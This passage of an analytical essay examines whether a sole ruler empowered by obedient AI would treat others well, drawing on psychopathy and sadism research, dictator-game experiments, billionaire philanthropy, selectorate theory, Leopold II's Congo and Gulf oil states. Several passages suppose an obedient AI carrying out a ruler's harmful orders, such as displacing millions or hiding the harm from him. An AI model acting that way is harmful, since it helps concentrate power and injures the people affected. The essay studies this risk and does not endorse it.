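At the other end of the range, some people undergo major surgery, with a small risk of death, to give a kidney to a stranger. In the United States, only a few hundred people do this each year, or roughly one or two adults in a million. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied them as a kind of opposite to psychopaths. For *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 donors and 20 people who had not donated. The donors were better at recognizing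 fear. Their right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in recognizing and responding to fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier studies had found the reverse in people with psychopathic traits.

In a later study, Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues (2018) applied painful pressure to donors and also had them watch a stranger receive it. The donors' brain responses to the stranger's pain and to their own were more alike than other people's were.

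These are small studies of people who had already donated, so they cannot show that a large amygdala makes anyone generous. They do make it more plausible that concern for strangers varies along a single continuum, with most people somewhere between the donors and the offenders. Few candidates for sole ruler would give a kidney to a stranger, but the abundance argument requires far less concern for others than that.

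### Wanting people to suffer

Someone can be at the callous end of this range without wishing anyone harm. Psychologists study the wish to harm as part of the "dark tetrad" of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. Narcissism is self-importance and a sense of entitlement, and Machiavellianism is a readiness to use people strategically. People who score highly on one trait tend to score highly on the others, as *What is malevolence?* explains, so adding up the percentages for each trait to get a total number of dangerous people would count some people more than once.

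The 2026 review *Psychopathy and Sadism* gives the usual definition of sadism, which is a tendency to take pleasure in other people's suffering. This differs somewhat from wanting others to suffer. A schoolboy who laughs when a bully falls into a pond may not wish for more such accidents, while a judge may want a murderer to suffer for decades and take no pleasure in it. A sole ruler who wanted people to suffer, but took no pleasure in it, could be as bad for them as a sadistic one.

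The best-known experiment on everyday sadism is reported in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013). Students chose among four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in painfully cold water. Killing meant dropping live pill bugs, from cups labelled with names such as Muffin, into a modified coffee grinder. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from harm. Just over a quarter of the students chose to do the killing. They had the highest average sadism scores, and the more sadistic of them reported enjoying it more.

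The first experiment presumably doesn't show that a quarter of students are a danger to humanity, since many people kill garden pests without a thought and everyone in the experiment had to pick something disagreeable. The second experiment in the paper is more worrying. Students could blast an opponent with loud noise, and the opponent never retaliated. Some students first had to earn the chance by doing a boring letter-counting task. Of the four dark traits, only sadism predicted a willingness to do the extra work. So some people will do a short, tedious task to hurt a person who has done nothing to them, which is what a negative balance would look like on a very small scale. But noise in a laboratory is much milder than torture, and the students knew that a university would not let them injure anyone.

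Survey results are more alarming. Researchers analysed more than 37,000 people's answers to an online survey, and over 16 percent of those people agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. *What is malevolence?* quotes this figure and reports that about 3 percent of people who took surveys on a website about dark traits gave combinations of answers that would be concerning in someone with influence over very powerful AI.

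Neither figure is a good estimate for the public. People who choose to take a test of their own dark traits may differ from those who don't. Also, "some people" could mean an abusive stepfather, a war criminal or the driver who killed a friend, and somebody who agrees with the statement might be happy for everyone else to live well. The 16 percent is better evidence of how many people hate someone in particular than of how many are sadists. Such hatred still matters to people in the position of the forty hated journalists.

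In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that even a ruler who enjoyed dominating people might cause less suffering than one would expect. The ruler could have minds built to flatter him or to be defeated as enemies, and Habryka suggests that minds designed so narrowly would probably not suffer. This may be right about a ruler who wants applause, but it is less convincing about a sadist, because *What is malevolence?* cites experiments suggesting that sadistic people care whether the victim is really in pain. If an AI supplied convincing actors, they would not satisfy a sadistic ruler who knew they were acting. Habryka accepts that people who want others to really suffer are the hard case for his argument, and he thinks they are very rare.

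### Does anyone care about nobody at all?

Commenters on Habryka's post argued heatedly over how rare it is to care nothing for others or to want them to suffer. Habryka wrote that he does not believe anyone has zero concern for all other people, since most things in biology vary by degree and he would be surprised if psychopathy were different. He has been disappointed whenever he has looked into the evidence for people who are wholly indifferent to suffering or who intrinsically enjoy causing it, and he compares the results to true-crime podcasts. He thinks people badly want to find categorically evil individuals and read the evidence accordingly.

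The taxometric studies support Habryka on the first point, and the measurement problems give him some support on the second. One of his own examples shows how easily a loose test can inflate the count. Another commenter had recommended a post about ideological fanatics, which described them as people with no moral uncertainty who defend their beliefs whatever the consequences. Habryka objected that the post put more than 500 million people in this category, including 200 to 250 million Christians. It had counted people who supported ideological violence, a far looser test than its description. Someone defending the post agreed that the figure for Christians was too high on the strict description, but guessed that perhaps a quarter of them would meet it.

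But a continuum is no reason to think that everybody cares at least a little. As Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rightly answered, one person's attitude to another can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their misfortune. Temperature is also continuous, and it can fall below zero. Taxometric studies can rule out a gap between psychopaths and other people, but they can't show where on the scale concern for others reaches zero.

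Another commenter pointed to people at the extreme, who blackmail children over the internet, force them to hurt themselves and tell each other how much they enjoy it. Prosecutors have read these conversations out in court. Whatever the faults of the psychological literature, it is hard to say these people care at all about those particular children.

Habryka might not disagree. After noticing that he had misread a comment, he added that many people probably have no concern for *some* others, and that he only doubted that anyone cares about *nobody*. He says that nearly all the powerful people whose biographies he has read cared about somebody. Others in the discussion guessed that many people love no one. The biographies are decent evidence that most rulers have loved somebody, though biographers rely heavily on family and friends, who have reasons to say so.

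A ruler's love for some people is weak evidence of how he would treat everyone else. Hitler gave up meat for moral reasons and, according to *What is malevolence?*, described the slaughter of animals in gruesome detail at dinner to put his colleagues off meat. He evidently cared about animals, but not about the people he murdered. A commenter under Habryka's post worried less about a permanent sadist than about a ruler who is indifferent to some group, because such indifference doesn't require psychopathy, only the limits on moral concern that most people already have. Habryka replied that a ruler who does not care about a kind of being would have no reason to create many of them. That is a fair reply about future people, but it doesn't cover a despised minority that already exists, or animals that a ruler keeps because he likes wild landscapes.

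### One percent, five percent or half

The participants also guessed at how common such people are, but they didn't all use the same definition. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one person guessed that around 1 percent of people would have more sadism than empathy once they were under no pressure. Another estimated that under 5 percent would want large-scale suffering after reflection, because otherwise "the world would look very different". The post's own guess is that 5 to 50 percent would still hurt others, for no strategic reason, once they felt perfectly secure.

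A simple model makes it easier to see what these guesses imply. Suppose people's empathy-sadism balances follow a bell curve, with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *σ*. The proportion below zero then depends only on *m/σ*, or how far above zero the average person is compared with how much people differ:

- If 1 percent of people are below zero, the average person is about 2.3 standard deviations above it.
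- If 5 percent are below zero, the average person is about 1.6 standard deviations above it.
- If half are below zero, the average person is exactly at zero.

At the top of the 5 to 50 percent range, the typical person would on balance be indifferent to whether others flourish or suffer, which fits hardly anything people know about their neighbours. The difference between 1 and 5 percent is much subtler, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. No existing test could detect it, because none has a zero point in the right place. A real distribution could also include more extreme people than a bell curve predicts.

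The psychopathy figures are close to the guess of 1 percent, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The people counted in the household surveys are callous, manipulative and often in trouble, but most of them may have no wish to hurt anyone when they have nothing to gain. Some sadists are also orderly, law-abiding people whom the checklist would miss. The commenter started from a rough figure of 10 percent for psychopaths, which is far above any household estimate and closer to the rates in questionnaire studies of students and office workers.

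The argument for under 5 percent is somewhat persuasive, because if one person in five enjoyed suffering for its own sake, easy and legal forms of cruelty would probably be more popular than they are. But everyday life is a poor test of large-scale wishes, since almost nobody has the means to act on them and most people would face punishment if they tried. The only figure here on human suffering that falls clearly between 5 and 50 percent is the online survey's 16 percent, which counts people who would like to hurt *somebody*. The lower end of that range is possible, but nothing in the data supports the upper end.

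Habryka also put the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture, as opposed to hatred of particular enemies, at about 3 percent. He has never met Putin and based this estimate on news reports and biographies. Psychologists could do little to improve it without interviewing Putin.

Even a perfect psychopathy test would measure people as they are now, with bosses, debts, rivals and police, and not what they would want if they were secure and rich. Some of what the checklist counts might disappear under those conditions. A man who lives off his girlfriends and lies about money would have no reason to do either if he were enormously rich. A woman who is cold and suspicious because she grew up among violent people might relax after a century of safety. But fear of consequences keeps other people's scores down, and a sole ruler would not have to fear prison. Someone who has wanted to hurt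 people since childhood could go through life with an unremarkable score because they have a good job and do not want to be locked up.

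## What do people give away when nothing forces them to?

Economists use the dictator game to study how people behave when they have nothing to gain by being kind. One player receives some money, often $10, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has to accept the decision. The players usually never learn each other's identity, and they play only once. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so the first player has a financial reason to make a reasonably fair offer. A dictator has no such reason and can keep all the money.

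Most people give away some of the money in dictator games, where one player, the dictator, decides alone how to split a sum with a recipient. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, so those who gave anything gave around 44 percent. Dictators gave more when the recipient seemed deserving, such as a charity, and students gave less than older adults. Dictators also gave less when they had earned the money, and a slightly smaller share when they had a larger sum to divide.

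One in three dictators in the dictator game gave nothing, a far higher share than any sensible estimate of the rate of psychopathy. But it doesn't take much callousness to keep $10 from an anonymous student who is no worse off than before, and most of those who kept the money would presumably rescue the same student from drowning. The gifts are also hard to interpret, because people may give for reasons other than wanting the recipient to have more.

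### When players can also take

When an experimenter gives a student money and asks whether they want to share it with someone who got less, keeping everything is the meanest option, and the student may give a little just to avoid it. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this by adding meaner options. The players were University of Maryland students. Each started with $5, and one player in each pair, the dictator, got another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away up to $5. In two other versions, they could also take money from the second player, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. A fourth version also let them take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

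| Version | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Could also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

A simple wish for the other player to have more money cannot explain these results. Someone who would rather give $1 than nothing should still prefer giving $1 when the experimenter adds an option to take $1. They might switch to taking, but they have no reason to switch to giving nothing. Yet the share of givers fell by half when taking $1 became possible, and the typical dictator in that version gave nothing. Nicholas Bardsley found much the same in an earlier experiment with different amounts. Engel's analysis showed no significant effect of an option to take, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann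 rechecked it in 2014 and found that the option substantially reduces giving.

This is bad for people who depend on a sole ruler, because he has more mean options than anyone has ever had. A student who keeps $5 has done the worst thing available, but a ruler who takes everyone's land and leaves them alive in small flats could have done much worse, so he may think he is being generous.

The version with earned money is more encouraging. About two-thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything, although they could have done so anonymously. People seem to respect what others already have. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments in which all the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Recipients end up with more in these games than in ordinary dictator games, even though the possible results are the same. So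 a ruler might leave people their houses and farms because he thinks of these as theirs, but feel no duty to share the other planets, which belong to nobody.

### Being watched, and looking away

In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter can often see who gave what. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith designed versions in which the experimenter could not tell, and giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipient and hear a little about them, the average gift rose to about half the money.

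The least generous results come from experiments that combine secrecy with earned money. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had dictators earn their money by answering exam questions and then divide it in complete privacy. Around 95 percent gave nothing. A man who has fought or worked his way to supreme power will almost certainly think he earned it, and he can act in private whenever he likes. If he behaves like these dictators, other people can't count on him to give up much of what he wants for himself.

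Other experiments show how people avoid feeling mean. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber had dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player, and $5 for each. Most took the fair option. In another version, dictators could still see their own payoffs but not the other player's, so the $6 choice might hurt that player or help them. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but many didn't click and took the $6.

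Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result when the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, so the dictators were probably hiding the facts from themselves as well as from an audience. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the results of many such experiments. About 40 percent of people chose not to learn the facts, and generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone was given them.

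People also choose more selfishly when they can share the blame. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version in which two dictators choose at the same time, and the third player gets only $1 if both choose selfishly. Each dictator is much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone.

A ruler with an obedient AI would never have to see the harm his orders caused. He could order a new capital on a river delta and leave the AI to deal with the four million people living there. He might be appalled to see soldiers dragging a family out of their home, but he could ask for a summary without photographs. An AI could be made to tell him such things whether he asked or not, but he would have to want an AI like that. He might not, since 40 percent of the people in these experiments would not press a button to learn how their choice affected someone else.

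### When there is more to give

All these sums are small, and people might be less generous when more money is at stake. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) examined 18 comparisons between dictators dividing smaller and larger amounts. Dictators gave a smaller share of the larger amounts, but the difference was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The difference grew with the gap between the amounts. On the trend line across experiments, a hundredfold increase lowers the share by a little under half a standard deviation.

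The larger amount was typically only $20, though. In one of the few exceptions, an experiment in Bangladesh, some dictators divided 100 days' wages. They gave a much smaller share than those who divided one day's wages. But when the researchers asked dictators to take from the other player instead of giving, the larger sum made almost no difference. Each half of that experiment had just 45 dictators.

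In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), people decided what fraction of a lottery prize they would donate to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prizes were €5, €100 and €1,000 (about a month's pay for someone their age), with around 170 people in each group. The fraction fell as the prize grew, but people still promised roughly 20 percent of the €1,000. The number who promised half hardly changed, but promises of the whole prize, which are easy to make for €5, disappeared.

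In the study with the largest sums, a pair of wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, from Kenya to Canada. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) reports that the recipients spent an average of more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. The $6,400 includes spending on family and friends, so the donations are a better guide to how people treat strangers.

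The researchers asked half the participants to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Those who posted gave an average of $1,954 to charity, against $1,440 for the others, according to Healthcare Economist. That gap could easily be due to chance. But even the private group knew they would have to report their spending to the researchers, and they had just received an extremely generous gift. They had also applied through the social media channels of TED, an organisation best known for its talks, and had to spend the money within three months, according to Big Think. The deadline gave them less reason to hold on to the money.

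People still give when the sums grow, but they tend to give a smaller share. If their selfish wants were close to satisfied, the share should grow, because each extra dollar would be worth less to them. We can learn little from these experiments about whether that ever happens, since almost everyone still wants more for themselves after receiving $10,000.

### What the very rich give

Billionaires are a better test, because few of them could spend their fortunes on themselves. According to 2025 figures from *Forbes*, reprinted by Graphic Online, the 400 richest Americans had given away 4.6 percent of their wealth over their lifetimes, down from 5 percent a year earlier. Three-quarters of them had given less than 5 percent, and 40 percent had given less than 1 percent. *Forbes* leaves out pledges and money still in a donor's own foundation, as ProPakistani (2026) notes. But a count that includes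 pledges is no higher. Fortune (2025) reports that billionaires gave or promised about 3.25 percent of their wealth over a decade.

Giving varies enormously around these averages. George Soros has given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune, according to Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*. *Forbes* estimates that Elon Musk has given 0.06 percent, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Warren Buffett is the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have given more than 10 percent.

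A ruler who gave as small a share as Musk has would still make everyone else extremely rich. If he owned the Sun and gave away 0.06 percent of its energy, each person on Earth would get more than all of humanity uses now. On this evidence, the optimists need only a ruler who gives about as much of his wealth as Musk, who gives unusually little for a billionaire, and who keeps giving a similar share when he has far more. But several of the 400 admit they have never given anything.

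The figures give less support to the idea that people give away what they no longer need. A man with $50 billion can already buy every house, meal and doctor he could use. If those were all he wanted, even a slight concern for others would lead him to give away nearly everything else. Hardly any billionaire does so while alive. Many evidently have wants that are never fully satisfied, such as control of a company, a higher place on a list of the richest people or a city on Mars. A sole ruler would lose some of these reasons for keeping wealth, because he could give away a star without losing control of anything and would have no rivals on the list. But if he wanted to build cities on other planets, he would still want to, and he could build more of them.

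Many rich people also say that they will give later. Under the Giving Pledge, which Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010, billionaires publicly promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Another Fortune (2025) article reports that of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had met the pledge by the time they died, and only one of them, Chuck Feeney, had given away his whole fortune while he was alive. Among living people who signed in 2010, one couple had given away half. Death forces a decision about what happens to the money, but a ruler whose AI had cured ageing could keep intending to give later and never do it.

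Billionaires also get tax deductions, grateful speeches and hospital wings named after them in return for their gifts. A ruler could have all of these without giving anything away, so some of the 4.6 percent would probably disappear if the donors had absolute power.

### Paying to make other people poorer

Some people will give up their own money so that somebody else has less. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players pay between 2 and 25 cents to "burn" a dollar of another player's winnings. Most players burned some money, taking the most from those who had the most, and many seemed to care whether those players deserved their winnings.

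Envy and resentment explain much of that, so later experimenters removed the inequality. In a "joy of destruction" game, both players start with the same amount of money and decide at the same time whether to pay a little to destroy some of the other's. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) found that around a tenth of players did so. When chance might destroy the money anyway, so the victim couldn't tell who was responsible, around a quarter did.

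That is more people than most forum writers think would enjoy cruelty, but losing a few dollars is not really suffering. Some players also destroy money because they expect the other player to destroy theirs, or because they want to finish ahead. Neither reason applies to a sole ruler, who is already ahead of everyone and whose money nobody can destroy. It may also matter that he would not be short of anything, because when Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Herrmann ran a similar game with livestock farmers in Namibia, those from the area with poorer grazing destroyed the other player's money nearly twice as often.

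The effect of secrecy is more worrying. More than half of the people who were nasty in the hidden version would probably have behaved well in the open one, and they were hiding only from an anonymous stranger in a game for small sums. This is the same weakness the dictator games revealed, that people are good partly because somebody would know if they weren't.

### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

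Most people would give more to a sister than to a stranger, and psychologists have measured how quickly generosity falls off in between. They call the fall social discounting. In *Social discounting* (2006), Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with the dearest in first place and a mere acquaintance in hundredth. The students then chose between an imaginary sum for themselves and $75 for the person in a particular place on the list. The sum they would give up followed a simple curve:

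v = V / (1 + k·N)

Here *V* is what the other person would receive, *N* is that person's place on the list, and *k* measures how steeply generosity falls. A student with a *k* of about 0.05, close to the typical student's figure, would give up about $71 so that the first person on the list could receive $75, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* reports that players in dictator games also offered a smaller share to more distant people.

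If the curve continued past the hundredth person to everybody alive, the last of 8.2 billion people would count for about 2.4 billionths as much as the ruler. But the curve flattens out so much that these small weights would add up to about 400 times the ruler's own. The hundred people closest to him would make up less than a tenth of that total.

A slightly different curve gives a very different answer. If concern fell by 2 percent with each place on the list, the hundredth person would count for 13 percent, close to the 17 percent on Jones and Rachlin's curve. But everyone together would then count for only 49 times as much as the ruler, and nearly all of that would come from the first few hundred people. Jones and Rachlin's curve fitted the students' answers better, but those answers covered no one more distant than an acquaintance, and nobody ranks people down to four-billionth place.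 People also rarely add up their concern for strangers, so someone who would give $12 to help one acquaintance does not feel a billion times as strongly about a billion of them.

Social discounting experiments are most reassuring for the people a ruler knows. His family, his friends and perhaps his old school would probably do extremely well. For a farmer on another continent, the result depends on whether the ruler's concern levels off at some small amount or keeps falling to nothing, and these experiments can't show which. They also leave out hostility, because they rank people from loved ones to acquaintances, and someone the ruler has known for thirty years and hates has no place on that list.

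### From ten dollars to a solar system

A dictator in a laboratory game who gives away $3 has $3 less to spend. A sole ruler could feed everyone and not notice the expense, so people who are selfish in the laboratory might still be kind in his position. In *Giving According to GARP*, James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) tested how much the cost matters by varying how much the other player gained for each dollar the dictator gave up. Many people gave more when giving was cheaper, but nearly a quarter kept everything at every price tested. Some of them might still give if it cost them almost nothing, but that is hard to test in a laboratory with real money.

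Cruelty would also take a smaller share of a ruler's resources. Zizzo and Oswald's players paid up to 25 cents to destroy a dollar of another player's money, while a ruler could destroy a city without noticing the loss to himself.

A ruler would also lose many of the ordinary reasons for being decent. Players in an anonymous game know that nobody can reward or punish them, but they arrive with habits from a life in which people could do both. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues have argued that such habits explain much of the generosity in these experiments, because being decent is usually in people's interest and they don't stop to recalculate. If they are right, a new ruler might behave well for years out of habit. But an hour-long experiment can't show whether he would still do so after a century in which rudeness, theft and broken promises had never harmed him.

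A ruler might behave better in front of a wife, children or old friends whose good opinion he wanted, much as players in the dictator game give more when somebody can see. But he could replace anyone who disapproved, or have the AI provide friends who never did.

Someone who receives $3 in a dictator game can spend it as they like, so the gift is a small version of resources that people control themselves. But even a dictator who gives away half the money is the only one who decides how to divide it.

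## How have rulers treated people they did not need?

Real dictators have had far more to give away than a student with $10, and many of them have killed people instead. But we can't tell what a dictator wants just from what he does. A president who has a popular general shot may have wanted him dead for years, or may have liked him and feared a coup. If fear explains most of what dictators do, a sole ruler with nothing to fear could be much milder than any of them. If they mostly do as they please, he would probably act as they have, on a larger scale.

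Good deeds are just as hard to interpret. A king who builds hospitals may care about his subjects, or he may need healthy soldiers. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a ruler had little need for a group's support, taxes or work.

### Why dictators pay generals and not farmers

The best-known account of what dictators have to do is selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. He and one of those colleagues, Alastair Smith, later wrote a popular version, *The Dictator's Handbook*. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of getting the privileges leaders hand out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, which may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

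Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend and needs 1,000 people to keep him in power. He can pay each of them $1 million. If he spent the money on roads and clinics instead, his supporters would benefit no more than anyone else, and they would soon look for another ruler. Now suppose he needs five million supporters. He could pay each of them only $200, and good roads and clinics may well be worth more than that to them, since millions of people can use the same road. So he would build them even if he didn't care about anyone.

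Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, also explains why dictators can keep so much for themselves. If a million people are eligible for those 1,000 places, a general who helps a rival into power can't count on getting one, because the new ruler has plenty of others to choose from. The general will therefore stay loyal for much less than $1 million, and the current ruler can spend the difference however he likes. Bueno de Mesquita judges that most autocrats loot the state, but a few, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China, have spent the money on the public. He writes that Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro also seem to have wanted to help the poor, but their policies did enormous damage.

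In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka draws on *The Dictator's Handbook* and reaches a hopeful conclusion. He is fairly sure that Putin doesn't love lying, faking elections or disposing of generals who might overthrow him. Putin probably does love being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for that. The handbook further supports this view with its rule that dictators should never take money from key supporters to improve ordinary people's lives, because the supporters will find someone who pays better. A dictator who would like to build clinics may therefore be afraid to, while a sole ruler guarded by obedient machines could build them without anyone's approval.

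But he would also lose democratic leaders' reason for building clinics. When a ruler needs no one, he can spend all his money as he likes, and selectorate theory doesn't predict how he will spend it. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and to control as much money as possible, but it doesn't account for how much they care about farmers.

### The king of Belgium and the owner of the Congo

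Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908, he also personally owned the Congo Free State, which was more than 70 times the size of Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because one man ruled two countries at once under different constraints.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote at the start of his reign, but that was a fairly large electorate for the time. He openly regretted parliament's limits on his power, yet he governed well. He supported a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment, and a law in 1889 that banned employing children under twelve. He also helped bring in compulsory primary schooling and votes for all adult men.

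In the Congo, he answered to no parliament, and he never went there. In 1891, his government claimed all vacant land, including most of the rubber forests, and made people gather rubber as a tax. In one company's territory, each man owed three to four kilos of dried rubber a fortnight. Gatherers soon exhausted the vines near the villages, and an official in another district estimated that meeting the quota took about 24 days of work a month. Soldiers and company guards whipped people who fell short, took their families hostage and burned villages that resisted. They also cut off the hands of people they had shot, some of whom were still alive, to prove to their officers that they hadn't wasted cartridges.

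Nobody knows how many people died. The Congo had no census until 1924, so any figure for the population in 1885 is a guess. Roger Casement, a British consul who investigated the abuses, thought the population had fallen by three million. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild put the fall at about ten million, or half the population. In 2020, the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson modelled several possibilities and estimated a fall of one to five million, with the lower end the most plausible.

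These are estimates of how far the population fell, through disease and a lower birth rate as well as killing. When Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold's regime may have killed as many as ten million people, he treats a high estimate of the fall as a count of killings. The historian Jan Vansina, who had once supported the estimate that the population fell by half, later estimated that violence killed less than 5 percent of the Kuba and Kete peoples and that disease killed far more. But Leopold's system made disease deadlier. It kept men in the forest until their fields failed and their families went hungry, and the soldiers it sent from district to district spread infections.

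Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold was closer to his real self as ruler of the Congo than as king of Belgium. Leopold inherited the Belgian constitution, but he could design the Congo's government as he liked, and he designed it to make himself and his backers rich. He behaved far worse where he had fewer constraints, which counts against Habryka's view.

### Greed, distance or indifference

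Leopold could ignore the opinions of the Congolese, but he needed their work, and much of the violence was a way of getting it. He reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic, because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. A ruler whose machines could collect the rubber would have no reason to whip anybody for it. To that extent, the Congo fits Habryka's view that rulers are mostly cruel as a means to something else.

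It also shows how little Leopold was willing to give up for other people. He made about 70 million francs from the system between 1896 and 1905. If the population was around ten million, that is 0.7 francs per person per year, or about 14 American cents at the exchange rate then. Counting only people in the rubber districts would make the figure several times higher, but still small. Leopold was already a king with palaces, and he could have ended the quotas by giving up this income. He spent much of it on grand buildings, much like the ruler with linear wants, who always prefers another monument.

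Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to Leopold's character. The Free State was short of money, since most of its capital came from Leopold and a treaty at first stopped it from charging import duties. With at most about 1,500 officials, it couldn't supervise a country that large. Army columns carried few supplies, so they raided villages for food and slaves. Parts of the region were already violent because of the slave and ivory trades. Other governments in the region that were short of money also handed territory to private companies, including that of France, a republic, in the French Congo. On this account, many people besides Leopold committed violence for their own reasons.

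If Roes is right, the Congo is weaker evidence about what Leopold himself wanted. It is still a warning about rulers who demand revenue and don't ask how their agents raise it. An obedient AI would have no debts or grudges, so it would be less likely to add cruelty nobody ordered. But it would carry out a careless order much more thoroughly than 1,500 officials could.

Distance made the suffering easier to ignore, but Leopold must have learned of it before long. George Washington Williams, an American who had travelled in the Congo, described the abuses in an open letter to him in 1890. Leopold later set up a commission to protect the Congolese, but it achieved little. A long campaign in Britain and the United States led Belgium to take over the colony in 1908. Conditions then improved considerably, even though Belgian voters needed the Congolese no more than Leopold had. Some forced labour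 continued.

Racism could also explain why Leopold treated his two countries so differently. Bueno de Mesquita plays this down by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese and plundered the country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu's example shows that a ruler can rob his people without being racist, but not that Leopold would have treated Belgians as badly as the Congolese if parliament had let him. A sole ruler might likewise treat people he thinks of as his own decently and still do terrible things to everyone else.

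*The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes how historians also dispute whether the deaths amounted to genocide. The legal definition requires an intent to destroy a people, and Hochschild thought the killing, though vast, did not strictly meet it. Greed and indifference explain Leopold's conduct better than a wish to see the Congolese suffer. An equally indifferent ruler with no use for their labour might have left them alone, unless he wanted their land.

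### Two oil states

A small and often foreign workforce can pump oil, so a ruler's income from it hardly depends on his people's work. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared how oil income affected ordinary people in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about AI and political power, quotes their figures. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each of them for decades.

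| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Slightly over $8,000 | Slightly over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figures child mortality and the others infant mortality. If they mean this literally, the gap is even wider, because infant mortality leaves out children who die after their first birthday.

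Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, had enough money to prevent many of these deaths. A 2006 survey found that about 77 percent of the population lived below the national poverty line, although output per person was among the highest in Africa. That year, Obiang's son, a government minister with an official salary of under $100,000, bought a house in Malibu for about $30 million.

Sultan Qaboos of Oman took the throne from his father in 1970 with British help. Oman had been exporting oil for three years, but it had only three schools and hardly any paved roads. Rebels were gaining ground in the southern province of Dhofar. Qaboos built schools, clinics and roads across the country, including in Dhofar, and defeated the rebels by 1976. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil normally keep the money for a small circle and build a welfare state only when they fear a revolt.

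The Intelligence Curse adds that a ruler can go back on such a bargain when the danger has passed. But Qaboos, who ruled for more than forty years after the rebellion, kept paying for schools and clinics. He may have feared another revolt, and when people protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs. He may also have been proud of the country he had built, and a sole ruler could feel the same pride even with no rebels to fear.

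Omani citizens got a good life but very little say in how the country was run. Foreign workers, who make up around two-fifths of the population, got much less. In 2013, the government set a minimum wage of 325 rials a month, about $845, for Omanis and none for foreigners. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that some employers took their domestic workers' passports, withheld their pay or beat them. The workers could not change jobs without their employer's permission. In Qatar, where only around one resident in ten is a citizen, a minimum wage has covered foreigners since 2021, but it began at 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and lodging. Qatar introduced it while its preparations for the 2022 football World Cup were attracting international attention.

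The Gulf states depend on foreign workers to build their cities and clean their houses, while many citizens have undemanding government jobs. So being useful to a ruler doesn't guarantee good treatment, and people can do well without being useful. Citizens have two advantages over the foreigners: the ruler regards them as his people, and they could revolt. A sole ruler would not have to fear a revolt, so his treatment of everyone else would depend on whether he regarded them as his people.

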